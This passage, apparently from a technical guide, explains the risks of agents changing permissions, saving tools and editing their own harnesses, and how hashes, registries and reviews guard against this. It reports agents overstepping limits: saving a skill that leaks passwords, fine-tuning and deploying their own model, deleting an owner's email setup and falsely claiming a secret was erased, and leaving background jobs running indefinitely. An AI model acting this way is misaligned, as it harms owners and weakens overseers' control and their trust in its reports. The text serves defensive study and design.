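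Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Claude took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

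Without auto mode, many users would probably review hardly any of an agent's actions. In June 2026, 43% of active users of the terminal version had a rule that allowed any command in a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A classifier that misses some dangerous actions is a clear improvement on these habits. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

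Users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. The difference suggests that people scrutinize a few substantial decisions more carefully than a long series of small ones, though a plan may simply give them more to disagree with.

None of these experiments measured how often people or the classifier catch an edit to permission settings. An operator can avoid depending on either by blocking the agent from writing to the settings file, since tasks rarely require it. If the date-import job needs database access, the agent can name the narrowest rule that would help and explain why. The user can then add the rule through Claude Code's `/permissions` menu.

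## Deciding whether a changed tool may be kept and reused

Tasks rarely require an agent to change its permission settings, but agents often write scripts, and some look worth keeping. For example, a date parser written for one supplier's file could be reused on files from other suppliers. **Promotion** means checking a tool used in one task and then adding it to the set that later tasks use. Success on one task is a weak reason to promote a tool, because a later task can differ in ways the agent had no reason to consider when it wrote the tool.

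The benefit of keeping a tool is also often small. Mak and colleagues detected no gain from saving tools when agents had a shell. A sensible default is therefore to delete agent-made tools when the task ends, unless the team has a particular reason to keep one.

### How a tool that worked becomes unsafe

Suppose the agent extends its parser during the Leeds job to convert the dates too. The parser looks for a date that makes sense in only one order, such as `25/04/2026`, which has to be day-first, and reads the whole file in that order. If it finds no such date, it assumes day-first, because the agent wrote it for a supplier in Leeds. That fallback never runs during the Leeds job. The agent saves the parser with the description "works out the date order of a supplier's file and converts the dates".

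Another agent later has to load a list of returned goods from one of the American office's suppliers. It finds the parser among the saved tools and runs it. The list covers only 1 to 5 May, so every date can be read as either day/month or month/day, and the fallback runs for the first time.

| Date in the file | Correct date | Parser's output |
|---|---|---|
| 05/01/2026 | 1 May | 5 January |
| 05/02/2026 | 2 May | 5 February |
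| 05/05/2026 | 5 May | 5 May |

The parser gives no error, all its dates are plausible, and nobody has changed its code since it worked correctly. The code still contains the assumption, but the agent chose the tool based on its description, which omits the assumption. The mistaken assumption about millimetres in SkillsBench carried over to a later session in the same way.

A tool can also become unsafe when different people control its input. In the Leeds job, the agent typed the file's name itself, so nothing goes wrong if the parser inserts that name into a shell command. But if a later job runs the parser on files uploaded through a website, a stranger can put a command in a file name, and the shell may run it.

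Other people may also come to rely on the tool, which makes it a shared tool like the import script, even if nobody decided that it should be. For example, if an analyst builds a monthly report on the parser's output, an agent that rearranges the output columns for its own task will break the report.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that tools which are safe individually can be dangerous in combination, so checking them one at a time can miss the danger. One tool might collect customer records into a single file for local use, and another might upload files to a partner. An agent that finds both could send the partner those records. The paper also calls the growth of a tool library an irreversible ratchet, because a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library. People can delete a tool, so "irreversible" is too strong, but they are less likely to examine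 one that seems to be working.

### Tests of tools that agents made and reused

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how often reuse goes wrong when the new setting contains a trap. They built 25 cases, each aimed at a different type of security flaw. In each case, an agent first received a harmless task, for which it could write and store a tool, and then a similar but riskier task.

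In one case, the harmless task and the risky task were both to extract an archive's contents into a given folder, but in the risky task the archive might contain a file named `../etc/passwd`. The two dots mean "the folder above", so a tool that follows the name literally writes outside the given folder and might overwrite a system file.

A model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent had handled the risky task safely. Across eight models, it found an average of 65.5% of runs unsafe, or 131 out of 200. It also assigned each failure to one of two causes:

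- In 34.5% of runs, the tool itself was flawed.
- In 31.0% of runs, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check along the way.

Scanning a tool's code before storing it could catch only failures caused by flaws in the tool. Nearly half of the failures came from tools that had no flaws, so a tool needs another check when an agent is about to use it in a new setting.

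The same research includes an example similar to the date parser. An agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. When the agent later used the tool on medical data, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient when combined with other records.

The researchers designed every case to expose a flaw, so the 65.5% figure doesn't estimate how often reuse fails in ordinary work. Each model was tested on only 25 cases, so the best result (56% unsafe) and the worst (76%) differ by five cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result and was also the judge. The 65.5% figure also doesn't show that reuse caused the failures, since an agent that wrote new code for the risky task might have made the same mistakes.

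The models are old now, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) repeated the test with 11 newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though later models have since replaced all 11. It reports unsafe reuse in 24% to 56% of cases, with an average of about 43%. This may reflect some improvement, but the repeat counted a failure only when the agent reused the stored tool, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The study also reports a rate of zero before agents could store tools, which is true by definition because an agent without a stored tool has nothing to reuse.

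### Outside code with hidden malicious content

Agents can also add tools by downloading other people's code. Shao and colleagues tested this separately by inserting malicious code into eight popular software projects, which gave them 371 samples. They gave each sample to a model as text and asked it to turn the project into a tool. Of the six models, Qwen3-235B refused most often, 7.28% of the time. GPT-4o refused only one of the 371 samples (0.27%).

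The researchers then told the model to assess whether the project was safe and to refuse if it wasn't. Refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but the models still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. The refusal rate on malicious projects also doesn't measure how many sound projects the instruction would lead a model to reject.

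In the 2026 repeat, models given no warning accepted between 82% and 95% of the malicious projects. The researchers then added a reminder that self-made tools, reused tools and downloaded code could be unsafe. The table shows the reminder's effect on five of the ten models that received it.

| Model | Unsafe reuse of its own tool | Malicious project accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% → 16% | 95.0% → 2.7% |
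| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% → 40% | 86.2% → 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% → 20% | 83.7% → 20.8% |
| Grok 4 | 48% → 32% | 94.4% → 70.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% → 52% | 88.2% → 86.8% |

For some models, the reminder nearly solved the problem of outside code. It helped much less with reuse, where the average across the ten models fell by eight points, or two cases in 25, and Gemini 3 Pro accounted for half of that drop. This is probably because a malicious project contains something an alert reader can find. When an agent reuses its own tool, the danger often lies in the difference between the old task and the new one, which a general warning doesn't point out.

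### Checks when saving and reusing

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied saved skills and tested safeguards that do more than remind the model to be careful. In their opening example, a user asks Claude Code to write a Git hook that sends a project's local settings, which often contain passwords, to an outside address the team uses, and to save the hook as the standard one. Much later, someone asks for the standard Git hooks in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that sends the local settings to that address.

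The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Malicious tasks alternated with related harmless ones, and the last three tasks, all harmless, ran in a new session. Only saved skills carried over between tasks, so any harm in the new session had to come through them. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent harness and skill-saving method, using four harnesses that all ran the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. Agents that saved nothing did almost no harm in the new session, a comparison that the earlier reuse tests lacked.

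The malicious tasks caused most of the harm. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. A company whose agents accept tasks only from its own careful staff therefore faces a smaller risk than one whose agents take requests from the public. But in two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, just three malicious tasks raised the rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

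Their safeguard, SafeEvolve, checks a skill both when the agent saves it and when a later task might use it:

1. A reviewing model reads the new skill and its history, gives it a risk score and marks any unsafe passages.
2. Another component deletes or narrows those passages. It cannot add text, which keeps it from introducing new instructions.
3. When a later task searches for skills, the system ranks them by usefulness and risk.
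4. If a task ends in harm, the system counts that against every skill the task retrieved, and retires a skill once the evidence passes a threshold.

A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also reruns a few harmless tasks with the repaired skill. If the repair has damaged the skill's useful part, the variant rejects the repair and reversibly quarantines the original skill. The researchers compared both versions with other safeguards on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants.

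| Safeguard | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness alone | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, which applies fixed security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |

SafeEvolve prevented most of the harm, but its agents completed fewer harmless tasks. The variant recovered nearly all of that loss. SecureClaw prevented about as much harm with much simpler rules, and its agents completed more tasks than those using either version of SafeEvolve. Each figure comes from 150 task runs, so the difference between 4.0% and 4.7% is a single run. The experiment gives good support for checking what agents save, but little for choosing SafeEvolve over simpler rules. Models judged these results too, but people labelled a sample, and an independent model agreed with the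 majority label about as often as the people agreed with one another.

A skill's success rate can't replace these checks. Saving skills increased the number of harmless tasks completed in 15 of the 21 combinations, and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. *SEABench* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that change themselves. They completed more tasks than unchanged agents in all but one of the combinations tested, and had more safety failures.

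### An agent that replaced its own model

The changes described so far did not alter the model itself, but an agent with enough access can do that too. The AI security company Irregular tested this in September 2026 with an open-weights model. The weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and anyone who can download them can fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

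Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an experiment in which one model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that the researchers had invented, and initially got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They didn't mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training software and a way to deploy a new model.

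The agent decided that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. From then on, the new version ran both the application and any later instance of the coding agent, so repairing one application had also changed the agent that would carry out future repairs.

Irregular found that several conditions affected how likely this was:

- More capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it.
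- Access to the weights and to training software made a proposal more likely.
- A clear way to fix the application itself made it less likely.

Agents proposed the replacement more reliably than they completed the whole of it. The researchers had also supplied everything an agent would need, and a model that has never seen a language is an obvious candidate for more training. The experiment shows that an agent can carry out the replacement during routine maintenance, but most agents work through a company's remote service and cannot access the weights of the model that runs them.

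Retraining can change much more than the fault it was meant to repair. Irregular showed that a model retrained in this way could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes reached every service and agent that used the model. They are also harder to find than the parser's fallback, because a reviewer can't identify a behaviour by reading a model's billions of numbers the way they could by reading a script.

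An instruction that names only an outcome lets the agent choose the method, within whatever access it has. Nobody had told this agent not to change the model, and fine-tuning is a normal way to improve a model's answers. "Repair the date import" could likewise mean editing the shared script, adding a setting for Leeds, or changing the dates already in the database. An operator can narrow the instruction by naming the parts the agent may change. As with permission settings, withholding the ability to put a new version into service is more reliable. Providing an easy, harmless fix, such as a date-order setting for each supplier, also helps.

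*Weight Coding* (2026) describes a better-controlled way for an agent to change a model. The agent edits the weights of a large recommendation system, following explicit goals and limits set by engineers. It tries each edit on one day's data and, if the effect is large, measures it again on other days. It discards any edit that helps on one day and hurts on another. The agent evaluated more than 2,000 variants, but engineers choose which of the remaining edits to test with real users. They then decide from the results which edited models the agent may put into service.

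### Changes that remain after the request

An agent's changes can also persist without anyone deciding to keep them. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a study from February 2026 in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents ran continuously in OpenClaw, with their own email accounts and unrestricted shells, and could edit any file in their workspaces, including their own operating instructions.

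In one case, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a made-up password secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, the agent suggested resetting the email account. It asked for confirmation, received it, and deleted its own email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. Asking for confirmation did not protect the owner because someone else had given it.

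In another case, an agent was asked to record the time of the last check in a file and watch whether that record became out of date. It started two background scripts that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version. In a related test, two agents relayed messages to each other for about an hour before ending their scheduled jobs. One had also created a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

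The wording of the request seems to have mattered. When a researcher asked the same agent to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it waited about three minutes and stopped. Unlike the request to watch a file, this one included a condition for finishing.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. They gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's defaults allow and ignored its advice against letting strangers talk to an agent. Still, the background scripts show why deleting files is not enough to make a change task-scoped. At the end of a task, the harness also needs to stop any processes and remove any scheduled jobs the agent started. Running the task in a disposable container, as Mao and colleagues did, gets rid of anything inside the container but does not undo changes to an outside account or database.

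### Checks before promotion

Researchers have tested some of the checks a tool could pass before promotion, but others remain proposals. The table applies each check to the date parser.

| Check | For the date parser | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record the tool's origin and assumptions | State that it assumes day-first when the file doesn't settle the order | Mao and colleagues tested a record of each skill's history, but only as part of SafeEvolve |
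| Scan the code for known flaws | Look for file names inserted into shell commands | Shao and colleagues proposed this but did not test it |
| Have a separate reviewer remove unsafe parts | Replace the fallback with an error message | Tested; without the deletion step, SafeEvolve's rate of harm rose from 4.0% to 7.3% |
| Rerun ordinary tasks after a repair | Convert the Leeds file again | Tested in SafeEvolve-UP, whose agents completed more harmless tasks |
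| Try inputs from other settings | Convert an American file that covers only 1 to 5 May | Not tested as a safety check |
| Assess the tool again at each reuse | Ask whether the new supplier's date order is known | Shao and colleagues proposed this but did not test it; Mao and colleagues tested ranking by risk |
| Retire the tool after it causes harm | Withdraw it when someone reports wrong dates | Tested; without retirement, retrieval of unsafe skills doubled from 8.7% to 17.3% |
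| Have a person approve promotion | Ask the owner of the import job | In use at the company in *Weight Coding*, with no comparison against doing without it |

Scanning belongs on the list even without a direct test, because flaws in new tools are common. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) examined tools that models had written to detect dangerous actions by agents. On average, more than 20% of the new tools from DeepSeek and GPT-4o had security flaws, according to a model that checked them against ten common types. Even tools written for safety had these flaws, so a tool's purpose is no reason to skip the scan.

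Some indirect evidence supports testing a changed tool on inputs from other settings. Lee (2026), in *RRSI*, studied automatic improvements to agent harnesses, including their tools, and warned that the gains can shrink or vanish outside the tasks used to develop them. Lee's method tries to prevent this by rejecting changes that suit only one benchmark, but it still gained up to 14.1 points on the tasks it trained on and at most 4.7 on five other benchmarks. These results measure performance, but a safety assumption can also fail to carry over to new settings.

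For the date parser, this is also the check most likely to find the fault. Rerunning the Leeds file would never reach the fallback, and a security scan would miss it because guessing a date order isn't a known vulnerability. A single American file with dates from early in the month would expose it. Someone other than the agent that wrote the parser should choose the test files, since an agent that didn't notice its assumption is unlikely to pick a file that violates it.

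Agents often use a script only once, so running every check on every script would take more work than most scripts are worth. The checks are worthwhile for a tool that several people want or that would take a lot of work to write again. If nobody is willing to spend half an hour testing the date parser, the team can delete it and let the next agent write its own.

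## Approving, versioning and rolling back tools

Checking a tool before promotion is useful only if later tasks run the version that passed. After a person approves a script, an agent can change it without changing its name. Software teams have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of their methods also work for agents' tools. They tie each approval to a file's exact contents, give every release a fixed version number, and keep old releases so that they can return to one. Returning to an old release restores the code but does not undo what the newer code did while it ran.

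### The same command running different code

Suppose the shared import script reads dates with this line, which puts the month first:

```
month, day, year = text.split("/")
```

The owner of the import job has read the script and allowed the command `python import_dates.py`. During the Leeds repair, an agent swaps two words:

```
day, month, year = text.split("/")
```

The allow rule still matches because the command hasn't changed. The log lists `python import_dates.py` on both Monday and Tuesday nights, although Monday's run read `03/04/2026` as 4 March and Tuesday's run read it as 3 April. Someone who later investigates the American office's wrong dates will find no sign in the log that the program changed.

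An approval can name the content hash of a tool's file as well as the file itself. A hash function such as SHA-256 in practice gives a different result after any edit, so the harness can detect changes made since the approval by computing the hash again before each run.

The team keeps these approvals in a manifest, a list of the tools that agents may run. The entry for the script might look like this, with an invented and shortened hash:

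```
tool:         import_dates
version:      1.0.0
file:         import_dates.py
sha256:       4be1a07c...
approved by:  owner of the import job
```

After the agent swaps the two words, its next attempt to run the script goes as follows:

1. The agent requests `python import_dates.py`.
2. A hook computes the file's hash and gets `d92f5e13...`, but the manifest lists `4be1a07c...`.
3. The harness refuses the call and tells the agent that the script no longer matches its approved version.
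4. The agent submits the edit for approval. The owner sees the changed line, realises that it would break the American office's imports, and rejects it.
5. The agent restores the original line and adds a setting for each supplier's date order, with month-first as the default. The owner tests this version on an American file and a Leeds file, approves it as version 1.1.0, and adds an entry with its hash, `80c6b3f4...`.
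6. The agent requests the command again. The hash matches the new entry, so the script runs.

The owner found the fault in the first edit. The hash check only made sure that the owner saw the edit before the script ran.

Under approval by content, even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the tool's hash and requires a new approval. Showing the owner only the changed lines makes each approval quick, but people who see many prompts read them less carefully. Approval by content therefore suits a shared tool that changes occasionally better than a scratch script that an agent rewrites every few minutes.

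### What the hash has to cover

A hash of `import_dates.py` covers only that file, so it would not reveal a substitute `csv.py` saved beside the script. The manifest therefore needs to cover everything in the script's folder and the versions of any libraries the script uses.

Settings can cause the same problem. In version 1.1.0, the date order comes from a settings file, so changing the entry for Leeds changes the imported dates without changing the script. The team can include the settings file in the hash, but then adding a supplier requires a new approval. Or it can leave the file out and limit who may edit it.

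Like the permission settings, the manifest must be somewhere the agent cannot write. Otherwise the agent could replace the old hash with the hash of its edited script.

An agent's background process could change the script after the harness hashes it but before Python reads it. The harness can prevent this by copying the script to a folder the agent cannot write to, then hashing and running the copy. It should also log the hash with each run, so that an investigator can see that Monday's and Tuesday's commands ran different code.

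### How a versioned registry works

A manifest may be enough for one team with a few scripts. When many teams share tools, they can use a tool registry, a catalogue that records each tool's publisher and versions. The new import script would pass through one in these steps:

1. The team publishes the script and its description as version 1.1.0, leaving version 1.0.0 unchanged.
2. A release program signs the script's hash with the team's secret key. The agent must not have access to this key, or it could sign its own edits.
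3. The registry records the publisher, version, hash and signature. From then on, it rejects any other file submitted as 1.1.0.
4. The person responsible for each job pins the version they have approved. The Leeds job pins 1.1.0, while the American office can stay on 1.0.0 until someone there has tested the new version.
5. The harness fetches the pinned version when it needs the tool.
6. The harness verifies the signature and compares the file's hash with the pinned hash. If either check fails, it does not run the file.
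7. If someone finds a fault in 1.1.0, the team marks that version as withdrawn and names a replacement. It keeps a copy of the file, because an investigator may need to know exactly what ran.

A hash identifies one file, so the hash of version 1.1.0 can't be used to check 1.2.0. A signature lets the harness confirm that 1.2.0 came from the same team, even though it has never handled that version before. But a harness that accepts anything the team has signed would run 1.2.0 before anyone outside the team had read it. Pinning the tool to an approved version prevents this.

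### Fixed versions and a fixed toolset

Registries often call their versions immutable, meaning that nobody can change the contents of a version after its release. The publisher can still release new versions at any time. An immutable toolset is stricter because the agent's tools stay the same throughout a task.

A long job can use two versions of a tool even if nobody alters a released version. Suppose the nightly import starts at midnight with 200 files to process, and the harness always fetches the latest version of the script. If the team releases 1.1.0 at 12:30 a.m., the job processes some files with 1.0.0 and the rest with 1.1.0. With a fixed toolset, the harness would record the versions at midnight and use those until the job finished.

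Freezing the toolset during a job makes results easier to repeat and faults easier to trace. However, the agent can't use a repair that arrives during the job, and a strict freeze would forbid even a throwaway parser that the agent writes for itself. An operator can keep most of the benefit by freezing only the supplied tools and letting the agent write its own in a temporary folder. But if the team withdraws a tool because it is dangerous, the harness should stop the job instead of continuing with the tool or quietly replacing it.

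*Ouroboros*, the self-rewriting agent whose changes several models review, lets its owner choose how much it can change. Light mode blocks edits to the agent's own repository. Advanced mode allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and pro mode allows edits to those files too, subject to review. For the benchmark tests, the researchers turned off changes to the agent's own code. One fixed version, running on Claude Opus 5, scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The score is good evidence of that version's quality, but it doesn't show that editing the harness during a task would have helped.

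### The Model Context Protocol registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to programs, called MCP servers, that provide tools. The official registry of these servers is working but still in preview, so its maintainers may make breaking changes or reset its data. According to the protocol's documentation, publishers must give each release a unique version string, and nobody can change that string or the release's other metadata afterwards. The registry accepts version strings in any format, and if it cannot parse one as an ordinary version number, it marks that release as the latest. This is another reason to pin a version instead of following the "latest" label.

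The registry stores information about servers, but their code usually comes from elsewhere, such as the public package collections npm and PyPI. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, the registry checks who owns an npm package by looking inside it for a name that matches the server's entry, which a stranger could not add to someone else's package. Publishers of downloadable bundles must also list a SHA-256 hash, but the registry does not validate it, so the software that installs a bundle has to compute the bundle's hash and compare it with the listed one.

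Agents' harnesses are meant to use the Model Context Protocol registry through other registries and marketplaces that copy its data. Since February 2026, publishers have been able to mark a version as deprecated or deleted and add a message pointing users to an alternative, as a code change mirrored on GitCode shows. The registry's documentation recommends that services copying its data keep this status up to date. If one doesn't, its users may keep installing a version that the publisher has withdrawn.

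A company can also run its own registry. *Manage Versions and Aliases* describes the one in MLflow, an open-source platform for managing AI software, where each version is a draft, active, deprecated or deleted. The draft status suits agent-made tools, because an agent could submit a draft and leave a person to make it active. People can also give a version an alias, such as "production". If someone moves the alias to another version, every harness that follows it gets different code. Permission to move an alias therefore needs as much protection as permission to release a tool.

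These rules make it possible to find out which version of a tool an agent used. Nobody appears to have measured whether agents that get their tools from such a registry cause less harm than agents that don't.

### Signed definitions and reviewed skills

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. One attack it is meant to stop is a provider changing a tool after a user has approved it. For example, a user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper", which requests permission only to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its provider changes the code to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the files it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so the user's software does not request approval again.

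Under ETDI, the provider signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, version, permissions, and the formats of its inputs and outputs. The user's software keeps a hash of the definition that the user approved and responds to later definitions as follows:

| Definition received | Response |
|---|---|
| The signature is invalid | Reject the tool |
| The tool is new to this user | Ask for approval |
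| The version is newer than the approved one | Ask for approval |
| The version is the same but the contents differ | Log possible tampering and ask for approval again |
| The version is older than the approved one | Allow, warn or block, depending on the operator's policy |

A tool's definition describes the tool but does not contain its code. The wallpaper provider could change the code on its server without changing the definition, and the hash would still match. The signature wouldn't help either, because the provider holds the key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the service's formal description of the requests it accepts. This would reveal a new type of request, but not a change to the code that handles an existing type. The import script is easier to protect because it runs on the company's own machine, where the harness can hash the script's code.

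Bhatt and colleagues also propose rules about which tools may call which others. Such a rule could stop a tool that collects customer records from sending them to one that uploads files, even if both tools had passed their own checks. They have published demonstration code for ETDI but no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much delay it adds.

Skills need similar protection, because Claude Code applies a changed skill within the running session. A skill's hash would have to cover every file in its folder, since a changed sentence in the instructions can affect an agent's behaviour as much as a changed script. *Ouroboros* instead starts a security review automatically when a skill is installed, and the user turns the skill on only afterwards. This feature is implemented, but a review at installation does not prevent later edits to the skill. The paper reports no test of how many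 unsafe skills the review catches.

### Editing a private copy

An agent can prepare its repair on a private copy of the import script while the nightly job continues to run the released version. A reviewer then compares the repaired copy with the released version, and if the reviewer approves it, the release program publishes it as version 1.1.0. If the reviewer rejects it, nobody has to undo anything, because no job has used it.

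The agent's private copy of the script also needs its own data. If it runs with the password for the live database, it can still put wrong dates into live records. Running it on a copy of the database, or even a few sample files, avoids this.

*Ouroboros* applies this method to an agent's entire harness. The main agent can start helper agents that edit separate copies of the code, but the helpers cannot commit changes to the live repository. The main agent checks each helper's changes against their hashes and a list of protected paths before merging them. A change to the harness's own code then goes through four steps:

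1. A fixed program checks its version number, size and handling of data.
2. The harness computes a fingerprint of the exact changes.
3. Several models review the changes. If too few of them complete a review, the result does not count as a pass.
4. The harness computes the fingerprint again and cancels the commit if anything has changed since the review began.

Any edit made after a review also cancels that review. Without this rule, an agent could submit a harmless change, wait for the reviewers to approve it, and add something else before the commit.

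The researchers have run one such agent, Hope, in public since February 2026. Over 161 days it made 1,085 commits to its own code, about seven a day. Reviewers considered 1,522 attempted changes and recently blocked 63.5% of attempts, but the block rate doesn't show whether they blocked the right ones. The researchers acknowledge that the reviewing models can have the same blind spots as the agent. The owner can also select a cheaper mode in which the harness skips the review of the whole repository. Reviewers who see only the changed lines may miss the effect on code that depends on them.

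Version history protects only what the agent has saved to it. During Hope's run, something deleted nearly all of a working copy that contained uncommitted changes. A rescue mechanism built earlier activated, but a team without one could lose hours of an agent's work. Committing often to the private copy is a simple precaution that doesn't affect the released version.

### Auditing new tools before release

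*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* found security flaws in many of the programs that models write to detect dangerous actions. It also tests a stricter process for adding such programs to a shared library. Its system, EVOLVE, runs each new program in a sandbox, and a model then examines the code for those flaws. If the model finds one, it repairs the program and checks it again, up to three times. EVOLVE discards any program that still fails.

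Four security researchers who had not worked on EVOLVE inspected samples of 120 programs it had written while working on three agent safety benchmarks. The samples came from before and after this process, and the researchers did not see the model's verdicts.

| Benchmark | Flawed before the audit | Flawed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| RJudge | 32 of 120 | 10 of 120 |
| ASSEBench | 29 of 120 | 9 of 120 |
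| AgentHarm | 25 of 120 | 7 of 120 |

Overall, the share of flawed programs fell from about 24% to 7%. The auditing model identified 20 of the 26 flawed programs that remained, so it missed flaws in only six of the 360 programs. This is good evidence that auditing and repair remove common security flaws. But like any security scan, the audit would miss a wrong assumption about date order.

The researchers also tested the library after freezing it. GPT-4o correctly classified 62.7% of 252 cases by itself and 78.2% with the frozen library. The test probably overstates the benefit for new cases, because EVOLVE had built the library while working through the same 252. But it does show that a library can still be useful after an agent stops changing it.

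EVOLVE often merges a new program into an existing one instead of adding it separately. This keeps the library small, but it changes a tool that other tasks may already use. A versioned library would need to release each merged program under a new version number, so those tasks could keep using the old version until someone had tested the change.

### Changes that pinning does not prevent

A matching hash shows that a file is the approved one, but the approved file may be faulty. The agent-made date parser had the same hash in the Leeds job, where it worked, and in the American job, where it produced wrong dates. If nobody notices such a fault before release, pinning makes every later run repeat it.

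A pinned tool can also depend on a service that changes. Suppose version 1.2.0 of the import script looks up each supplier's date order in a company directory. If someone corrects or corrupts the directory, the script gives different dates although its hash has not changed. Recording the values it looks up in the log would at least let an investigator find the cause. Tools that call a language model have the same weakness. *Ouroboros* warns that switching an agent to another model can change what the agent refuses to do, how vulnerable it is to hostile instructions and how much it costs, without a visible change to its tools, so it treats the choice of model as a setting to audit.

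A change in a service can also break a tool. Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, call this interface drift. One component requests something from another by name, but the provider has since changed what it supplies under that name. The directory might start returning `DMY` where it used to return `day-first`. The script would still find the directory, but would then stop with an error or, worse, fall back to month-first.

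A general shell is a bigger gap, because an agent with one can bypass the registry by running an edited copy of `import_dates.py` or typing the code directly.

The company can still control what unapproved code can reach. It can give the live database's password only to the program that runs released tools, and keep the password out of the agent's sandbox. The agent can then try any version of the script on sample files, but only an approved version can write to the live database, even if the agent ignores the registry.

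### DeepSeek Harness and changes during a run

In most harnesses, an agent can add scripts and skills but cannot replace the program that runs its loop. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a more flexible one, DeepSeek Harness, in August 2026. The company says every capability in it is a plugin that developers can swap, including the tools, storage, sandbox and loop.

*Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* (2026) explains that an agent using DSH can write a new tool as a plugin and load it without interrupting the task. The plugins run inside the harness's own process. An underlying framework, Cordis, tracks each change a plugin makes when it loads, such as registering a command or starting a background job, and reverses those changes when someone removes the plugin. If a new version of a plugin fails to load, Cordis returns to the last version that worked.

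This rollback is more thorough than replacing a file, because it also removes leftover commands and background jobs. But it starts automatically only when the new code fails to load. A plugin that reads every date in the wrong order would load normally, so it would not trigger the rollback. *DeepSeek Harness 真正赌的不是插件，而是AI 能不能修改自己* (王, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes self-improvement as variation multiplied by selection, and argues that DeepSeek has built good machinery for making changes but not for deciding which ones to keep.

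According to 王, self-modification is off unless an operator turns it on. Operators should be cautious about doing so, because plugins can run in the same process as the harness. Shi and colleagues say that checks inside the programming language cannot contain a malicious plugin running in that process, and that untrusted code needs a separate sandbox. Since the sandbox in DeepSeek Harness is itself a plugin, an operator should also make sure the agent can't replace it.

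Many people already use other developers' plugins. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness* gives company figures for 4 November 2026 of 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 third-party plugins. DeepSeek plans an official marketplace, which could offer the version records and signatures described above. The harness's own releases were hard to trace at first. noze's *DeepSeek Harness* found that, three days after launch, the newest package on npm did not match any version of the public source code, so people who read that code before installing the package could not be sure they had read what they installed.

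Most operators have little need to change tools inside a running harness. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* looked for an everyday task in which loading plugins during a run had a decisive advantage and found none. Restarting Codex with a new configuration takes two or three seconds, and an edited skill file takes effect the next time the agent reads it. The only capability Codex could not easily match was replacing the agent's loop during a run.

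### Emails, payments and other effects that remain

Even a perfect record of a plugin's changes covers only what the harness controls. Shi and colleagues, who developed Cordis, count something as inside the system if the system alone can change it and can also restore its earlier state. A scratch file in a private folder meets both conditions, but a file that other programs can write to does not, because restoring it might erase their changes, and those programs may already have acted on what it contained.

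An action that crosses the boundary usually has two stages. To send an email, a program first opens a connection to a mail server and then sends the message. Cordis can close the connection when it removes the plugin, but by then the message has already been sent. Hope, the agent built on *Ouroboros*, occasionally sent people the same message twice. It found the fault and added a check, which passed review and prevented further duplicates, but people still had the duplicates they had already received.

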